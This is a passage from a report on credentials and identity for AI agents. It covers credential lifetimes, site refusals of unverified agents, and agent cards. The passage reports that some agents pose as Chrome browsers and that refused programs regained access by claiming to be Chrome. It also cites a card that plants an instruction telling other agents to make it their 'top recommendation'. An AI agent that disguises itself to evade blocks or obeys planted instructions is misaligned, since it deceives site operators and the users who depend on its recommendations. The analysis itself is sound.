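| Misuse if the thief can't renew it | At most five minutes | Three days if sellers learn of the revocation at once, up to 30 if they never do |
| Misuse if the thief can renew it | About three days | About three days if sellers learn of the revocation at once |
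| Renewals per agent | 288 a day | About 12 a year |
| Effect of a one-hour failure at the issuer | Every agent loses its credential | None, if agents renew early |

Short-lived credentials therefore work best when the key for renewing them is kept somewhere the agent can't reach. They also make everyone depend on the issuer staying online. If credentials last five minutes, an issuer with 10,000 agents would have to handle about 33 renewals a second. A network could use five-minute credentials for payments and longer ones for requests that can do little harm, such as reading a catalogue.

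Even very short token expiry times don't help while the leak is still open. Moltbook's developers made their first fix less than two hours after Wiz contacted them, and finished about an hour and a half later. Until they closed the database, anyone reading it could have collected new tokens as soon as the site issued them.

### Refusing agents without an identity

Many agents have no identity that an outsider can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found that only seven publish both a stable name for their web requests and the network addresses they use. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI.

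Public agent cards are rarer still. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid A2A cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The survey would have missed agents on companies' private systems. The protocol doesn't require signatures, so others may not be able to verify an agent's card.

A shop could refuse every agent that can't prove its identity. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how websites already treat such agents. They sent requests to 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name the program gave. When it identified itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, 21.2% of the sites refused it, compared with 0.5% when it identified itself as the Firefox browser and 5.7% when it appeared as an unknown bot.

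The sites had some reason to refuse, because the researchers' program wasn't ChatGPT-User. Chen and colleagues also tested Anthropic's genuine web fetcher, which connects from addresses the company publishes. It received 77% of the pages in a sample that sites had refused to serve to an unverified program using its name. This suggests that many sites object more to the lack of proof of identity than to the agent itself.

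But these refusals reward dishonesty. When programs that had been denied access under AI names called themselves Chrome instead, 61% of the denials disappeared. A shop can refuse an agent that identifies itself, but may not recognise one posing as a customer's browser. It could demand proof from every visitor, but that would drive away human customers too.

Refusal also affects the agents' users. When Chen and colleagues gave models the block page instead of the real page, the models' answers usually differed in ways that mattered to the user. The test covered only 38 refused pages, but the effect was large for all six models. Refusal affects small developers most, because they often don't have their own published network addresses. Signed requests would be easier for them, since a developer needs only a domain where they can publish a key.

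A tiered rule that required proof only for larger orders would avoid some of these costs.

### Why agents have no Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt gives website owners free certificates that almost every browser accepts. It can do this because it certifies only that the applicant controls a domain, which software can check automatically. Browser makers choose which issuers to trust and warn users about sites without a valid certificate, so website owners have a strong reason to get one.

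An agent with its own domain can already use a Let's Encrypt certificate for its server. A similar service that certified agents themselves would first need a definition of what counts as one agent, and standards bodies haven't agreed on a definition.

No group of companies has the browser makers' role for agents either. The closest equivalents are the companies that deliver and protect websites. In Chen and colleagues' sample, Cloudflare and Akamai served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Cloudflare already runs programmes that recognise registered bots and signed agents, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). If both companies accepted credentials from a free issuer, agents' operators would have a good reason to get them. The two companies would then have a lot of power over which agents could use the web.

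The larger problem is that a free, fully automated issuer can't limit how many identities one party holds. Let's Encrypt will certify 20 domains for the same person, which is harmless because browsers don't treat each website as an independent vote. A similar issuer for agents would let Birch's owner get valid credentials for 20 agents and have each one reviewed by the other 19. To prevent this, the issuer would have to charge a substantial fee or give up full automation to check who its applicants are.

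A free issuer could still confirm that an agent holds a particular key, that the key belongs to a particular domain, and that today's agent uses the same key as yesterday's. With document checks, it could also name a company. It couldn't confirm that five wholesalers set their prices independently, that an agent is still following its owner's instructions, or even that a language model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity.

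The issuer also could not confirm that an agent's description of itself is honest. Two reviewers read the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had found, discussed the few they disagreed about, and labelled 28 suspicious or malicious. One card, for a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, includes an instruction for other agents to make it their "top recommendation". Einstein's operator controls the domain where the card appears, so the operator could get a valid certificate without changing the card's text.
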